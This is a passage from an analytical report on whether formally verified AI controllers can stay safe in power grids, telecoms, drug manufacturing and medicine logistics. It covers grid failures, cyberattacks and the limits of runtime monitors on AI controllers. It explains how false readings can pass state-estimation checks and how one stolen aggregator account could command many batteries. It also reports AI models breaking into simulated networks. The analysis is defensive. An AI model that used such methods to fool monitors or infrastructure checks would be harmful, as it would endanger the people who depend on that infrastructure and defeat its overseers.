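The fluctuations mattered mainly because they raised the voltage, and the loss of synchronization came after the cascade had begun. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that even much higher inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy rotating machines provide, would not have prevented the blackout. A controller with a proof about frequency alone would therefore have controlled the wrong quantity. The early explanation was reasonable to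 report in June 2025, when investigators had little other evidence, but a team building a world model at that time might have made the same mistake.

A proof about voltage on the operator's own model would probably not have held either. Red Eléctrica (2025) says in its incident summary that its daily calculations always assumed every plant complied with the regulations, so the proof would have depended on voltage support that some plants did not deliver. A gatekeeper that checked each dispatch against steady voltage limits would probably have approved the dispatch at 12:32, because every voltage was then within its limits.

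Depending on its threshold, a specification might not have flagged the high voltage. Spain's voltage stayed above 1.1 times its normal value for 16 seconds, according to a blog's copy of part of the final report, *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The European scale for classifying incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. Engineers don't use that scale to run the grid, but a team that copied its threshold into a specification would have recorded no voltage violation before the blackout.

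A sound over-approximation would have had to allow for any number of generators missing their targets at once, because the 75% rule permitted this. It would also have had to allow for relays acting at any voltage at which nobody had tested them. The proof would then very likely have failed, giving the operator a reason to hold larger reserves of reactive power. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations show that such reserves could have prevented the cascade.

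Those reserves cost money, and Dalrymple hoped that AI would, among other savings, reduce the number of conventional plants that operators keep running as a precaution. The operator's model overstated the voltage support from several large conventional plants, so an AI that minimised costs using that model could have made the problem worse by running too few of them.

Red Eléctrica argues that the event went far beyond what any grid is designed to survive. Operators normally plan for the loss of any one component, and the company's report lists as many as twelve such failures. But each disconnection raised the voltage that caused the next, so the number of failures is very weak evidence of how unlikely the blackout was. If the failures had been independent, each with a probability of 1%, the probability of all twelve coinciding would have been 1 in 10²⁴.

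### North American plants that disconnected unexpectedly

The same weakness has appeared in North America in *inverter-based resources*, which are solar, wind and battery plants that connect to the grid through power electronics. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, analysed ten major disturbances since 2016 in which such plants unexpectedly cut their output. *NERC Level 2 Alert on Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, from NERC's regional partner MRO, puts the total reduction at nearly 15,000 MW, including about 10,000 MW between 2020 and 2024. It names inadequate models and inadequate studies as the two main causes.

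NERC's May 2025 alert, *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, adds that planners had not predicted these events and that NERC's own studies could not replicate them. The failure to replicate them is more worrying. Planners may have missed an event only because nobody simulated that particular fault, but a model that can't reproduce the result of a known fault is missing something about how the plants behave.

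According to NERC's *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report*, inverter-based plants are harder to model than conventional generators partly because they depend on software. A technician can update the software and change how a plant responds to a fault without visibly changing the plant, and the planner's model will be wrong unless someone sends her the new settings. NERC's earlier alert, *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, urged owners to review the parameters and controls installed in the field.

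MRO's *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* attributes many model problems to a lack of ownership, accountability and technical rigour. The manufacturer knows the software, the plant's owner chooses the settings, and the grid planner runs the simulation, so each can assume that someone else has checked the model. ESIG, an association of grid specialists, describes planners without good information as working with "unverified building blocks".

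Ten events occurred in about nine years, slightly more than one a year, with an average loss of about 1,500 MW. At that rate, a one-year proof that covered all these grids and relied on the same models would more likely than not have its assumptions broken. This is an estimate of δ, not of the chance of a blackout, because a large grid can often survive a loss of that size. A single operator would see fewer such events, but δ would still be so large that strengthening the proof would achieve almost nothing.

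The number of plants that need accurate models is growing too. Inverter-based resources now generate 33% of electricity in MRO's region, up from 13% in 2016, according to MRO's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*.

### Solar roofs behind one meter

The candidate task depends on even smaller devices, about which operators know less. ARIA's 2024 call listed keeping network models up to date, for instance by adding new rooftop solar panels, among the problems teams might work on. The teams might therefore have had to create accurate records of local networks themselves.

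Installing a meter on the local transformer solves only part of the problem, because the meter measures consumption minus solar output. Suppose it reads 20 kW at noon. According to the records, ten houses on the street have solar panels that produce 4 kW each, so the model estimates that the street is using 60 kW. In fact 25 houses have panels, which produce 100 kW, and the street is using 120 kW. If high voltage switches off all the panels, the model predicts a load of 60 kW on the transformer, but the real load is 120 kW, which would overload a transformer rated at 100 kW.

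The modeller could assume that every house has panels. With 40 houses, the reading might then omit up to 160 kW of solar power, and the load could jump to 180 kW. The 100 kW transformer would fail that test on most sunny days. Counting the panels in aerial photographs would give a tighter limit without relying on paperwork, though it wouldn't reveal batteries in garages. Meters on the devices would be better, as long as they reported quickly enough.

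In Spain, panel members had to rely on data from two inverter manufacturers to show that rooftop systems disconnected as the voltage rose. Power Magazine reports that these systems were mostly invisible to both national and local operators. A company that pools household batteries would know about its own customers' devices, but not about the solar panels next door that share the same transformer.

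### Old controllers in a factory

A factory can keep an industrial controller for decades if it still works, because stopping production to replace it may cost far more than the controller. The proof about the mixing tank and its hatch applied to a program the engineer had in front of her. If she has only a printout from 2004, a proof about the printout may not hold for the machine, because somebody may since have bypassed the hatch sensor to keep the line running while a spare part was on order.

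The best solution is to copy the program out of the controller and verify the copy. If the software that reads the program no longer runs, or nobody knows the password, an engineer can try to work out the program by testing the controller. A controller with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 2²⁰, or about a million, input combinations. At ten tests a second, she could try them all in about 29 hours.

But the controller may also store information, such as whether the motor was already running. With ten yes-or-no values in memory, there are 2³⁰ combinations of inputs and memory, which would take about 3.4 years to test. In practice it would take longer, because she can't set the memory directly and has to find a sequence of inputs that produces each state. She could also miss a timer that changes the program's behaviour after the motor has run for an hour.

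She can avoid the problem by installing, between the old controller and the motor, a simple new relay that cuts the motor's power whenever the hatch is open. The proof can then allow for any command from the old controller. This is a sound over-approximation, and it reduces performance very little because nobody needs the motor to run with the hatch open.

The same approach works less well for the candidate task of producing a good batch. A relay can keep a vessel below its maximum temperature, but it can't guarantee a good batch if an undocumented routine in the old controller sometimes adds feed. Replacing the controller would remove the uncertainty, but a drug company would have to stop production and show that the new equipment makes the same product.

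Sensors also drift as they age. If an oxygen probe's reading falls by 2% a day relative to the true value, it will be about 25% too low after two weeks (0.98¹⁴ = 0.75). A controller that relies on the probe will then add oxygen the cells don't need. Staff can correct the drift by comparing the probe with samples, so the size of the error depends on how often they take samples.

### Records of cells and shipments

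A mobile operator may have equipment from several manufacturers and generations, which makes even a simple rule hard to apply consistently. In the earlier example, sleeping cells woke when the load on the anchor carrier passed 60 units, and the anchor could carry 100. Suppose one manufacturer's equipment reports the load every minute and another's reports a 15-minute average. Fourteen minutes at 36 units and one minute at 100 give an average of about 40. The second system would leave the cells asleep even though the anchor had been full for a minute.

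The inventory of sites can be wrong too. If a contractor tilts an antenna downwards to fix interference and doesn't record the change, the model may still show it covering a road that it no longer reaches. Nobody notices while a neighbouring cell covers the road, but drivers lose their signal when the AI puts that cell to sleep. The operator is slow to learn of the mistake because a phone without a signal can't report the gap. The operator could find such gaps by driving the route with a test phone while the neighbouring cell is asleep, and repeating the test after each change to the site.

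In logistics, records are usually least accurate during a disruption, when planners need them most. Suppose a storm delays hundreds of medicine shipments. Drivers and warehouses send 120 corrections an hour, but the staff can enter only 100. After ten hours, 200 corrections are waiting and each new one takes two hours to reach the system. The AI may then assign a van that left an hour ago or promise stock that is already gone. Every impossible instruction produces another correction, so the backlog grows faster.

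Adding computing power to the planner wouldn't help, because it would produce plans faster but still from the wrong positions. Automatic tracking would help much more, but a supplier with an old system may still send its updates by email. The backlog also makes it hard to put a limit on the error, because a record that is normally ten minutes old can be several hours old in a crisis, and the average age over a year wouldn't show this.

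### Why wrong models last, and how to correct them

Even a change that needs no new equipment can take years. Red Eléctrica's proposed rule requiring all generators to control voltage was still awaiting approval when the blackout happened, and an update to another of its procedures had been pending since 2021. EPRI's 2025 presentation puts the operator's first use of the renewable plants' voltage control only in the last quarter of that year.

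Checking every installation is also slow. An engineer can feed a relay a simulated rising voltage and record when it trips, which gives a much firmer limit than a certificate. But if a country has 2,000 plants and its engineers can test five a week, one round takes almost eight years. By then, the owners of the first plants may have changed their settings. So besides testing, the operator would need to lock the settings or require owners to report every change.

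Real disturbances test many plants at once without anyone having to stage a test, and American regulators have begun to use them more systematically. ESIG's *June 24 2025 Meeting Recap* (2025) describes new NERC standards for inverter-based plants that cover recording disturbances, staying connected through them, and checking each plant's performance afterwards. In February 2025, the federal energy regulator approved the standards on recording and on checking performance. The Iberian panel similarly recommended that operators investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, and that they get data without negotiating for it after each incident.

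These rules should improve models, but a plant that stayed connected at 425 kV in one disturbance may still disconnect at 435 kV. A proof needs a limit that covers conditions the grid has not yet experienced, and a direct test of the relay is better evidence for that limit than years of uneventful operation. Some plants have complicated software that may respond to the speed of a change as well as its size, and a short series of tests is unlikely to reveal everything such a plant might do.

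### Revised scores for dynamics and observable state

| Candidate task | Known and predictable dynamics | Observable state | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids: balancing with small devices | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 | Plants have repeatedly disconnected when models did not predict it, and operators can't see many small generators |
| Telecommunications: cell sleeping | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1–2 | Loads are measurable, but coverage with neighbours asleep may rest on old site records |
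| Manufacturing: biopharmaceutical process | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | Undocumented controllers and drifting probes add to the variation between batches |
| Logistics: medicine supply | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1–2 | Stock records can be good on ordinary days, but fall behind during disruptions |

The evidence for lowering the grid's scores is much stronger than for the other changes, because investigators have examined real grid failures in detail. The score ranges for telecommunications and logistics depend on the company. An operator that tests coverage after every site change, or a distributor whose tracking stays up to date in a crisis, could justify a score of 2.

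The grid's score for dynamics could return to 2 if the operator used only plants and devices with tested, locked settings and assumed that everything else could disconnect at any time. That assumption would require larger reserves. Returning the score for observable state to 2 would also require measuring the small generators that share a network with the controlled devices, including those whose owners have no contract with the operator.

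## Cyber exposure

All four candidate tasks scored 3 for trusted signals, but only because their models treated every measurement and command as genuine. Attackers can falsify both and, unlike storms or worn-out sensors, can choose when and where a failure happens. This undermines much of the reasoning behind the small values of ε and δ.

### How attackers break a guarantee

Attackers can cause simultaneous failures that a model treats as independent. On 29 December 2025, attackers cut off at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms from their operators, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national team that responds to cyberattacks. CERT Polska adds that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may give access to many of them.

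Attackers can also pick the inputs. A controller might be safe for all but one in a billion of the combinations of readings it could receive. If it makes one decision a second and the readings vary at random, it will meet a dangerous combination about once in 32 years. An attacker who knows the combination and can set the readings can produce it in one second. A proved bound that averages over random inputs gives no protection against such an attacker. A proof that covers every input still holds, because there is no dangerous combination to pick.

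Even that proof depends on the inputs being true. Suppose a line that can carry 105 MW supplies a substation serving two towns. The real load is 100 MW, but false readings put it at 80 MW. The AI proposes letting batteries in the towns draw another 20 MW. The gatekeeper calculates a total of 100 MW, which is within the limit, and approves the proposal. The line then carries 120 MW, even though the decision was correct given the readings.

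### Why past failures cannot give δ

About 300 years of comparable operation without a failure supported an upper limit of one equipment failure in a hundred years. But the absence of successful attacks in the same record may only mean that nobody tried or that the attackers weren't skilled enough, and either could change within a month.

The number of attempts matters as much as the quality of the defences. If attackers make *n* independent attempts in a year and each succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

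1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If *s* is 0.1%, ten attempts give a 1% chance of at least one success, and a thousand give 63% against the same defences. Real attempts aren't independent, since a flaw that defeats one attacker's tool may defeat them all. But cheaper attempts still let attackers search more systems for a weakness.

Failure records can also contain attacks that nobody recognised. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a heat-and-power plant whose turbine stopped that morning. Contractors were working on the site, so the company assumed they had stopped it by mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks.

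An annual rate would also leave out timing. The Polish attacks coincided with snowstorms and low temperatures, when a loss of heat would have been most dangerous. That may have been chance, but an attacker can wait for such weather.

A team can instead state what it assumes attackers can do, which security engineers call a *threat model*, and prove that the specification holds against any attack within those limits. For example, a controller could read three meters on the same line and use the middle value. If the meters show 98, 100 and 102 MW and an attacker changes the last to 20, the middle value is 98, which still comes from a meter the attacker hasn't changed. An attacker who controls two meters can set the middle value to almost anything. The proof therefore covers one false meter with certainty, and δ becomes the probability that attackers can falsify two. This probability is more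 clearly defined than the frequency of attacks, but the team still can't get it from maintenance records.

### False readings that agree with each other

Grid control rooms have long had to deal with faulty meters. They use *state estimation*, which finds the voltages and angles that best fit all the readings. Because there are more meters than unknowns, software can check whether the readings are consistent.

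Let *z* be the list of readings, and *h*(*x*) the readings that perfect meters would give if the grid were in state *x*. Leaving aside that more accurate meters count for more, the check calculates

r(*z*) = the smallest value of ‖*z* − *h*(*x*)‖² over all states *x*

This is the squared distance between the actual readings and the nearest set of readings that a real grid could produce. The software raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold based on the meters' ordinary errors. But if the readings exactly fit some possible state *x*′, then *z* = *h*(*x*′) and the distance is zero, even if the grid is in a different state.

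At the substation, the meters on the incoming line and the two outgoing lines should show 100, 60 and 40 MW. If the meter on the first outgoing line breaks and shows 75, the outgoing lines add up to 115 instead of 100, and the check raises an alarm. False readings of 80, 50 and 30 pass because the outgoing lines still add up to the incoming one, as they would on an evening with lower demand.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that all existing checks based on the DC approximation shared this weakness, because they assumed bad readings would disagree with the rest. In their simulations of a grid with 1,122 meters, falsifying ten was usually enough to give one chosen quantity a chosen false value.

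In practice, an attacker would need to know the grid's current layout, which changes often and which companies normally keep in their control centres. The attacker would also need to alter readings from protected sites, and experienced operators might notice that something was wrong. An AI that acts without waiting for an operator would remove that safeguard, unless someone had built similar checks into the system.

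Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, found that the weakness extends beyond the DC approximation to the full AC equations and to detectors that learn from data what consistent readings look like. They argue that it comes from the set of physically possible readings, so a better algorithm of the same type can't remove it. Methods that look for unusual changes over time are a different type, but they need a sequence of readings and might miss a gradual change.

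A verifier therefore cannot assume in a proof that readings are true just because they have passed a consistency check. None of this shows how often such an attack would succeed on a real grid.

Protecting some of the meters only partly helps. If nobody can alter the incoming meter at the substation, the outgoing readings have to add up to 100 MW. An attacker could still hide 10 MW of load on the first town's line by reporting 50 and 50 instead of 60 and 40.

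### Changing the grid to expose false readings

A later defence, *moving target defence*, makes small changes to the grid that attackers can't predict. For example, equipment on a line can change the line's reactance. On the two-point line from the power-flow equations, a reactance of 0.5 and an angle of 30 degrees give a flow of 1 unit. If the operator raises the reactance to 0.55, the same angle gives 0.91 units. An attacker who still reports 1 unit at 30 degrees is then sending readings that are inconsistent with the new reactance.

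*Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (Xu, 2021) designs such changes to guarantee a minimum detection rate against all unknown attacks, even with noisy meters, and tests them in simulations. A guaranteed detection rate is much more useful to a verifier than a good average, because attackers would look for the worst case. But some false readings may fit the grid both before and after the change. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) relates the size of this set of readings to how many quantities an attacker can still falsify independently.

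The most useful result for a proof is a limit on how far an undetected attacker can mislead the controller. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) proves that, under a related defence, an attacker can't push the estimated state more than a certain distance from the real one without disturbing the consistency check. A world model can include a limited error. For example, if the undetected error on a line could never exceed 10 MW, the gatekeeper could keep 10 MW of the line's capacity unused.

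The defence needs adjustable equipment on enough lines, and the new settings have to stay secret. If attackers can read the commands to that equipment, they can update their false readings to match, so the operator has to protect those commands as well.

### What happened at the Polish sites

The Polish attacks are useful evidence because they affected remote control, business computers and industrial controllers on the same day, with different results.

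At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the equipment that distribution companies use to monitor and control each site. The farms kept generating, and the national grid stayed stable. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk, but that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the grid at that time.

The attack would have made an AI fail at the candidate task. To balance the grid with many small devices, an AI has to monitor and command them, and it could have done neither at these farms. Engineers could still reasonably call this a failed attack on the electricity supply, because Poland had enough other plants that didn't depend on those links.

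The attackers also targeted a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. After a long period inside its network, they tried to destroy the data on the company's machines, but security software blocked them. At least in its final stage, the attack was on the business systems around the plant.

The plant whose owner suspected the contractors was smaller and supplied heat to about 50,000 people. The attackers stopped its industrial controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and the process water treatment system. Staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network. The outage was short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

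This was literally a failure of control, and it matters for manufacturing because factories use the same kind of controller. The proof that the mixing tank's motor stays off while the hatch is open applies only while the controller runs the verified program, and a stopped controller runs no program. Stopping the controller is probably safe for the motor, but a culture of living cells needs a continuing supply of food and oxygen.

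Investigators disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska attributed the attacks to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security firms ESET and Dragos had attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group. A threat model needs to include attackers who prepare for months and want to destroy equipment rather than steal money, whichever group was responsible.

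### The attacker to assume in 2026

Preparation of that kind used to require a skilled team, but AI is making some of that skill cheap. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes how two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network it had built, although nobody had planted a way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts, so *n* in the formula above can grow quickly.

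The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no defenders were watching the network. A configuration error also gave the models more initial internal access than intended, though no passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who said the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

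Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a research company's office network, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks on turbines or reactors. The institute has a separate test for those attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* evaluated seven models on a simulated corporate network and a simulated industrial control system, and found that performance kept improving as the models used more computing power.

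The trend matters more for δ than any one result. AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models exceeded both trends. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If a grid operator estimated δ from ten years of security records, almost all of its data would be outdated by that standard.

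So far, real attackers seem to be using AI mostly to exploit old weaknesses faster. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays a TechCrunch article, the NCSC has recorded several incidents since September 2026 that involved autonomous hacking tools, some of them free to download. The tools found weaknesses such as weak passwords within minutes. This is mildly encouraging because companies know how to fix weak passwords, but many have known how for decades and still haven't done it.

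### One account, many devices

The candidate grid task has an unusual weakness because one company may control a very large number of devices. For example, an aggregator might control 100,000 home batteries, each able to charge or discharge at 5 kW. Normally, some charge while others discharge. If an attacker took over the aggregator's account while all of them were charging and switched them all to discharging, the grid would gain 100,000 × 10 kW = 1,000 MW within moments. Verifying the controller in each home would not prevent this if every controller accepted the order as genuine.

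Each battery could wait for a random time of up to ten minutes before acting on a command to make a large change in power. The same reversal would then happen at about 1.7 MW a second, giving other plants time to respond. The delay has to be built into the battery itself, where someone using a stolen account can't change it. The delay would also stop the batteries from responding quickly to an emergency, one of their most valuable services, unless they reacted to their own frequency readings.

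Cell sleeping has a similar weakness. A gatekeeper can refuse every AI request to switch off the carrier that provides coverage, but an attacker in the operator's management system could send the command straight to the cells. A subtler attack would falsely report that the carrier is nearly empty, so that the other cells stay asleep while calls fail. The operator could fix much of this cheaply by making the radio equipment reject remote commands to switch off coverage and letting each site wake its own cells based on the load it measures. The drawback is that engineers would sometimes have to drive to a mast to switch it off.

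A drug company can protect its signals better than either of them, because the vessel, the probes and the controller are all in one building and need no internet connection. It can also fit three oxygen probes and use the middle reading. This protects against one probe giving a false reading, but not if all three send their readings through the same compromised computer.

For medicines, the control task is almost inseparable from the business systems. The controller's sensors are stock records, orders and temperature logs, and its commands are bookings. An attack on a wholesaler's ordinary office software would therefore be an attack on the controller. If someone using a supplier's account reports stock that doesn't exist, the AI may promise it to a hospital, and every check on the finished plan will pass. If someone replaces a temperature log showing a peak of 15°C with one showing a steady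 5°C, the AI will deliver spoiled vaccine because the false log satisfies its rule against doing so.

### What verified software offers

A proof about software can account for every input an attacker might choose. For example, a device might accept messages that begin with a two-byte number giving their length. If the program uses that number without checking it, a wrong value could make the program overwrite its own memory. The number has 65,536 possible values, and testers who try the usual ones may never find those that cause the error. A proof can cover all of them, with any message contents.

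In his interview with ARIA, Davidad says that HACMS, a programme run by the American military research agency DARPA, proved a decade ago that formally verified software can be made "meaningfully secure". Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. Davidad expects AI to make the process faster and cheaper. His claim is brief and his plans depend on it, and "meaningfully" leaves open how much safer a whole system became.

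His proposed firewall would secure connections over the open internet between two points, such as a control room and a substation. This is a good target because the permitted traffic is easy to write down, the program can be small, and nobody has to model the weather or drivers. The proof would resemble the one about the hospital's guest Wi-Fi, except that the team would also verify the firewall's own code.

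After turning towards cybersecurity, ARIA invited teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each component. The red team complements the proofs because it can look for false assumptions, which a proof-checker can't do.

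According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of remote services. Verified software could remove many flaws in applications and remote services. It would do much less about phishing and misuse of valid accounts, because software that works as designed still lets in the wrong person if they have the right password.

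It can be hard to tell whether attackers exploited a software flaw or used a stolen password, as the attack on wind and solar farms in Poland shows. Each affected farm had a device that served as both firewall and remote access point. The attackers reset these devices, and CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of them. It found that some had contained serious software flaws in the past and that none required two-factor authentication. A verified firewall would have ruled out an attack through a flaw in its code, but not one with a stolen password.

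Suppliers and hardware also leave gaps in the protection a proof gives. A proof applies to one version of a program, so a supplier's update can replace verified code with unverified code unless the device rejects updates that come without a proof. The proof normally assumes that the processor works as documented and that nobody has physically tampered with the device.

Neighbouring sites can also expose a plant. The attackers reached the smaller Polish plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the distribution company used to communicate with its sites. CERT Polska recommends that companies trust such a network no more than the internet if they can't control or verify its configuration. A verified firewall at the plant could have enforced that advice, but only if its rules had treated the private network as untrusted.

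Verifying one component may therefore reduce the total risk less than the effort involved suggests. If a system has five independent routes in, and each gives attackers a 2% chance of success in a year, the total chance is about 9.6%. Completely closing one route lowers it to about 7.8%. The real improvement could be even smaller, because attackers who find one route closed will spend more time on the other four.

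### Revised scores for trusted signals

| Candidate task | Apparent score | Revised score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids: balancing with small devices | 3 | 1 | False readings can pass consistency checks, and one compromised company can command many devices |
| Telecommunications: cell sleeping | 3 | 1 | One compromised management system can switch off coverage or hide an overload |
| Manufacturing: biopharmaceutical process | 3 | 1–2 | A plant can isolate the vessel and duplicate its probes, but many controllers have outside connections |
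| Logistics: medicine supply | 3 | 1 | One supplier's account can introduce false stock or temperature records |

The evidence is strongest for the grid, where attackers have recently cut off remote control at dozens of sites at once. The scores for cell sleeping and medicine supply depend more on how such systems are usually set up. A distributor that accepts stock updates from any email address would score 0, and so would an aggregator whose batteries all share one password.

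Cell sleeping has the easiest route to a 2 because the operator owns the cells and can have each site protect its own coverage. The grid would need limits built into millions of devices made by different companies, protected meters, and enough spare capacity to cover whatever false readings could still hide.

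## Whether monitors, backup controllers and narrower tasks can restore the guarantee

Firms, engineers, old equipment and attackers all raise δ, the probability that a world model's assumptions fail. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI expected some of this and have proposed widening the model, watching for signs that it is wrong, keeping a backup controller ready, or giving the AI a narrower task. They and their critics disagree about how much these remedies can achieve outside software.

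### The dispute over world models

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing library with about a million users, says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers overclaim. He says a world model doesn't solve the safety problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent that time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why.

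Moving a problem can make it easier. For the street with ten chargers, modelling changes the question from "is this AI safe?" to "can any charger draw more than 7 kilowatts?", which an electrician can answer. In Spain, the equivalent question was whether every plant would stay connected up to the required voltage, and nobody knew. So the objection is strong for the grid but has little force for the street. Threat modelling is also less of an alternative to a world model than it seems, since both need the same list of things that could go wrong.

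Hatfield-Dodds also says that even small language models are far too big for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the framework checks what a large model proposes rather than proving anything about its internal workings.

Another critic, Andrew Dickson, doubts that anyone can model physical systems well enough. Engineers verified the onboard software of Perseverance, the rover that landed on Mars in 2021, but their proof did not cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software and programming errors. Eliminating those errors would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%. He adds that if proofs about physical outcomes were practical, self-driving cars would probably have them by now, because such proofs would be worth a great deal of money.

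Ammann replies that a model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. It can be used to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature or having complete data about the starting conditions. This answers the part of Dickson's argument that assumes a molecule-by-molecule simulation. It doesn't explain where such a limit comes from. A breaker can set one for a charger, but there may be nothing to set one for next week's demand for a medicine.

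Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework paper, replies that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. No method can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, but programmers can write programs for which the answer is easy to prove. He thinks the same approach works for hardware. His argument is convincing for new equipment, but he also expects a dangerous transition in which older systems remain vulnerable, and older systems make up most of a power grid.

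He also argues from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a system has a safety property, a formal proof of it must exist. But the theorem is about what follows from a set of axioms, so if the voltage at which a particular relay trips isn't among the axioms, no proof can depend on it.

Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but to powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary. This is fair, and it applies to ARIA's original plan, since ARIA hoped that success on a grid would persuade governments to restrict the most powerful AI. He also thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but one that would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is true only of an unconditional guarantee. A proof shows what happens while its assumptions hold, and a monitor checks whether they still do, so there is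 good reason to want both.

### What a wider model costs

Suppose a line can carry 100 MW and the forecast load is 80 MW. If the forecast can be wrong by up to 10 MW, the load might reach 90 MW, so the AI can safely use the remaining 10 MW. If the forecast can be wrong by up to 25 MW, the load might reach 105 MW, which leaves no capacity for the AI. The operator then has to cut the load by 5 MW for the proof to hold, even though 20 MW of the line's capacity would go unused on an average evening.

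Errors from many sources make this worse. If the forecast depends on ten neighbourhoods, each uncertain by up to 3 MW, a sound model has to allow for all ten being wrong in the same direction, which is 30 MW. If the errors were independent and typically 3 MW each, the total would typically be off by about 9.5 MW. The team can recover much of the line's capacity by assuming independence, but this brings back an assumption that fails when a shared price signal or a cold evening affects many neighbourhoods at once.

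A shorter forecast is a better way to recover capacity. The load tomorrow evening may be uncertain by 25 MW, while the load in five minutes is uncertain by only 2 MW. If the AI asks for permission every five minutes, it can use 18 MW of the line. Ammann similarly argues that guarantees over short periods can still be very useful. But the AI must be able to give the capacity back within those five minutes, which is easy if the power is going to a car charger but impossible if it is going to a factory that needs two hours to shut down.

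People may also be tempted to choose the range that gives the result they want. An operator that has paid for an AI controller will prefer the 10 MW estimate to the 25 MW one, and ten quiet years may seem to support the lower estimate. Someone whose project doesn't depend on the range should therefore set it.

### Monitors have to be early enough

A runtime monitor compares what happens with what the model allows. If the model says that a load will be between 70 and 90 MW and the meter shows 96, the model is wrong, whether or not the line is overloaded yet. Let *m* be the share of assumption failures that the monitor notices and the fallback handles in time. As long as the proof also covers switching to the fallback on a false alarm, the earlier bound becomes

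P(V) ≤ ε + (1 − *m*) · δ

With a δ of 1% a year and an *m* of 90%, the second term falls to 0.1%, a much larger improvement than a better proof could give. But *m* is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a monitor handles at least 90% of failures, a team would have to see it handle 29 in a row. NERC's ten major disturbances occurred over about nine years across North America, so at that rate 29 would take about 26 years. Engineers can stage failures much faster, but they can stage only the ones they have thought of.

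The time available to respond varies widely. If a line takes ten minutes to overheat, a meter that reports every minute is fast enough. In Spain, the grid collapsed 27 seconds after the transformer near Granada disconnected. A monitor would have detected the disconnection at once, but the operators' main remedies were far too slow.

A slower monitor might have helped more. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes "safety performance indicators", which are checks on lesser claims that support the important one. For example, a self-driving car might be expected to stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If it often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, and the owner can find out before it hits anyone. A grid operator could similarly record whenever a generator absorbs less reactive power than the model predicts. Several large Spanish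 generators missed their targets more than a quarter of the time, so such a record could have exposed the problem well before anyone needed that voltage support.

Sensitive monitors also raise false alarms. A monitor that checks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year, so a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 checks produces about 53 false alarms a year. If the model is wrong once a year, only about one alarm in 54 is real, and staff may start to explain alarms away, as Nokia did at Optus. Switching to the backup automatically avoids relying on staff to act, but the operator then has to accept the backup's drawbacks about once a week.

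Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that have their own reliable source of information about the world from guards that don't. If a drone must stay within a permitted block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system without AI can detect when it is about to leave and override its controls. A guard on a self-driving car usually has to rely on machine learning to find pedestrians, so it may make the same mistakes as the main system. In the candidate tasks, a temperature probe on a transformer is like the navigation system. No comparable measurement exists for the solar panels behind a street's single meter, or for stock that a supplier reports but doesn't have.

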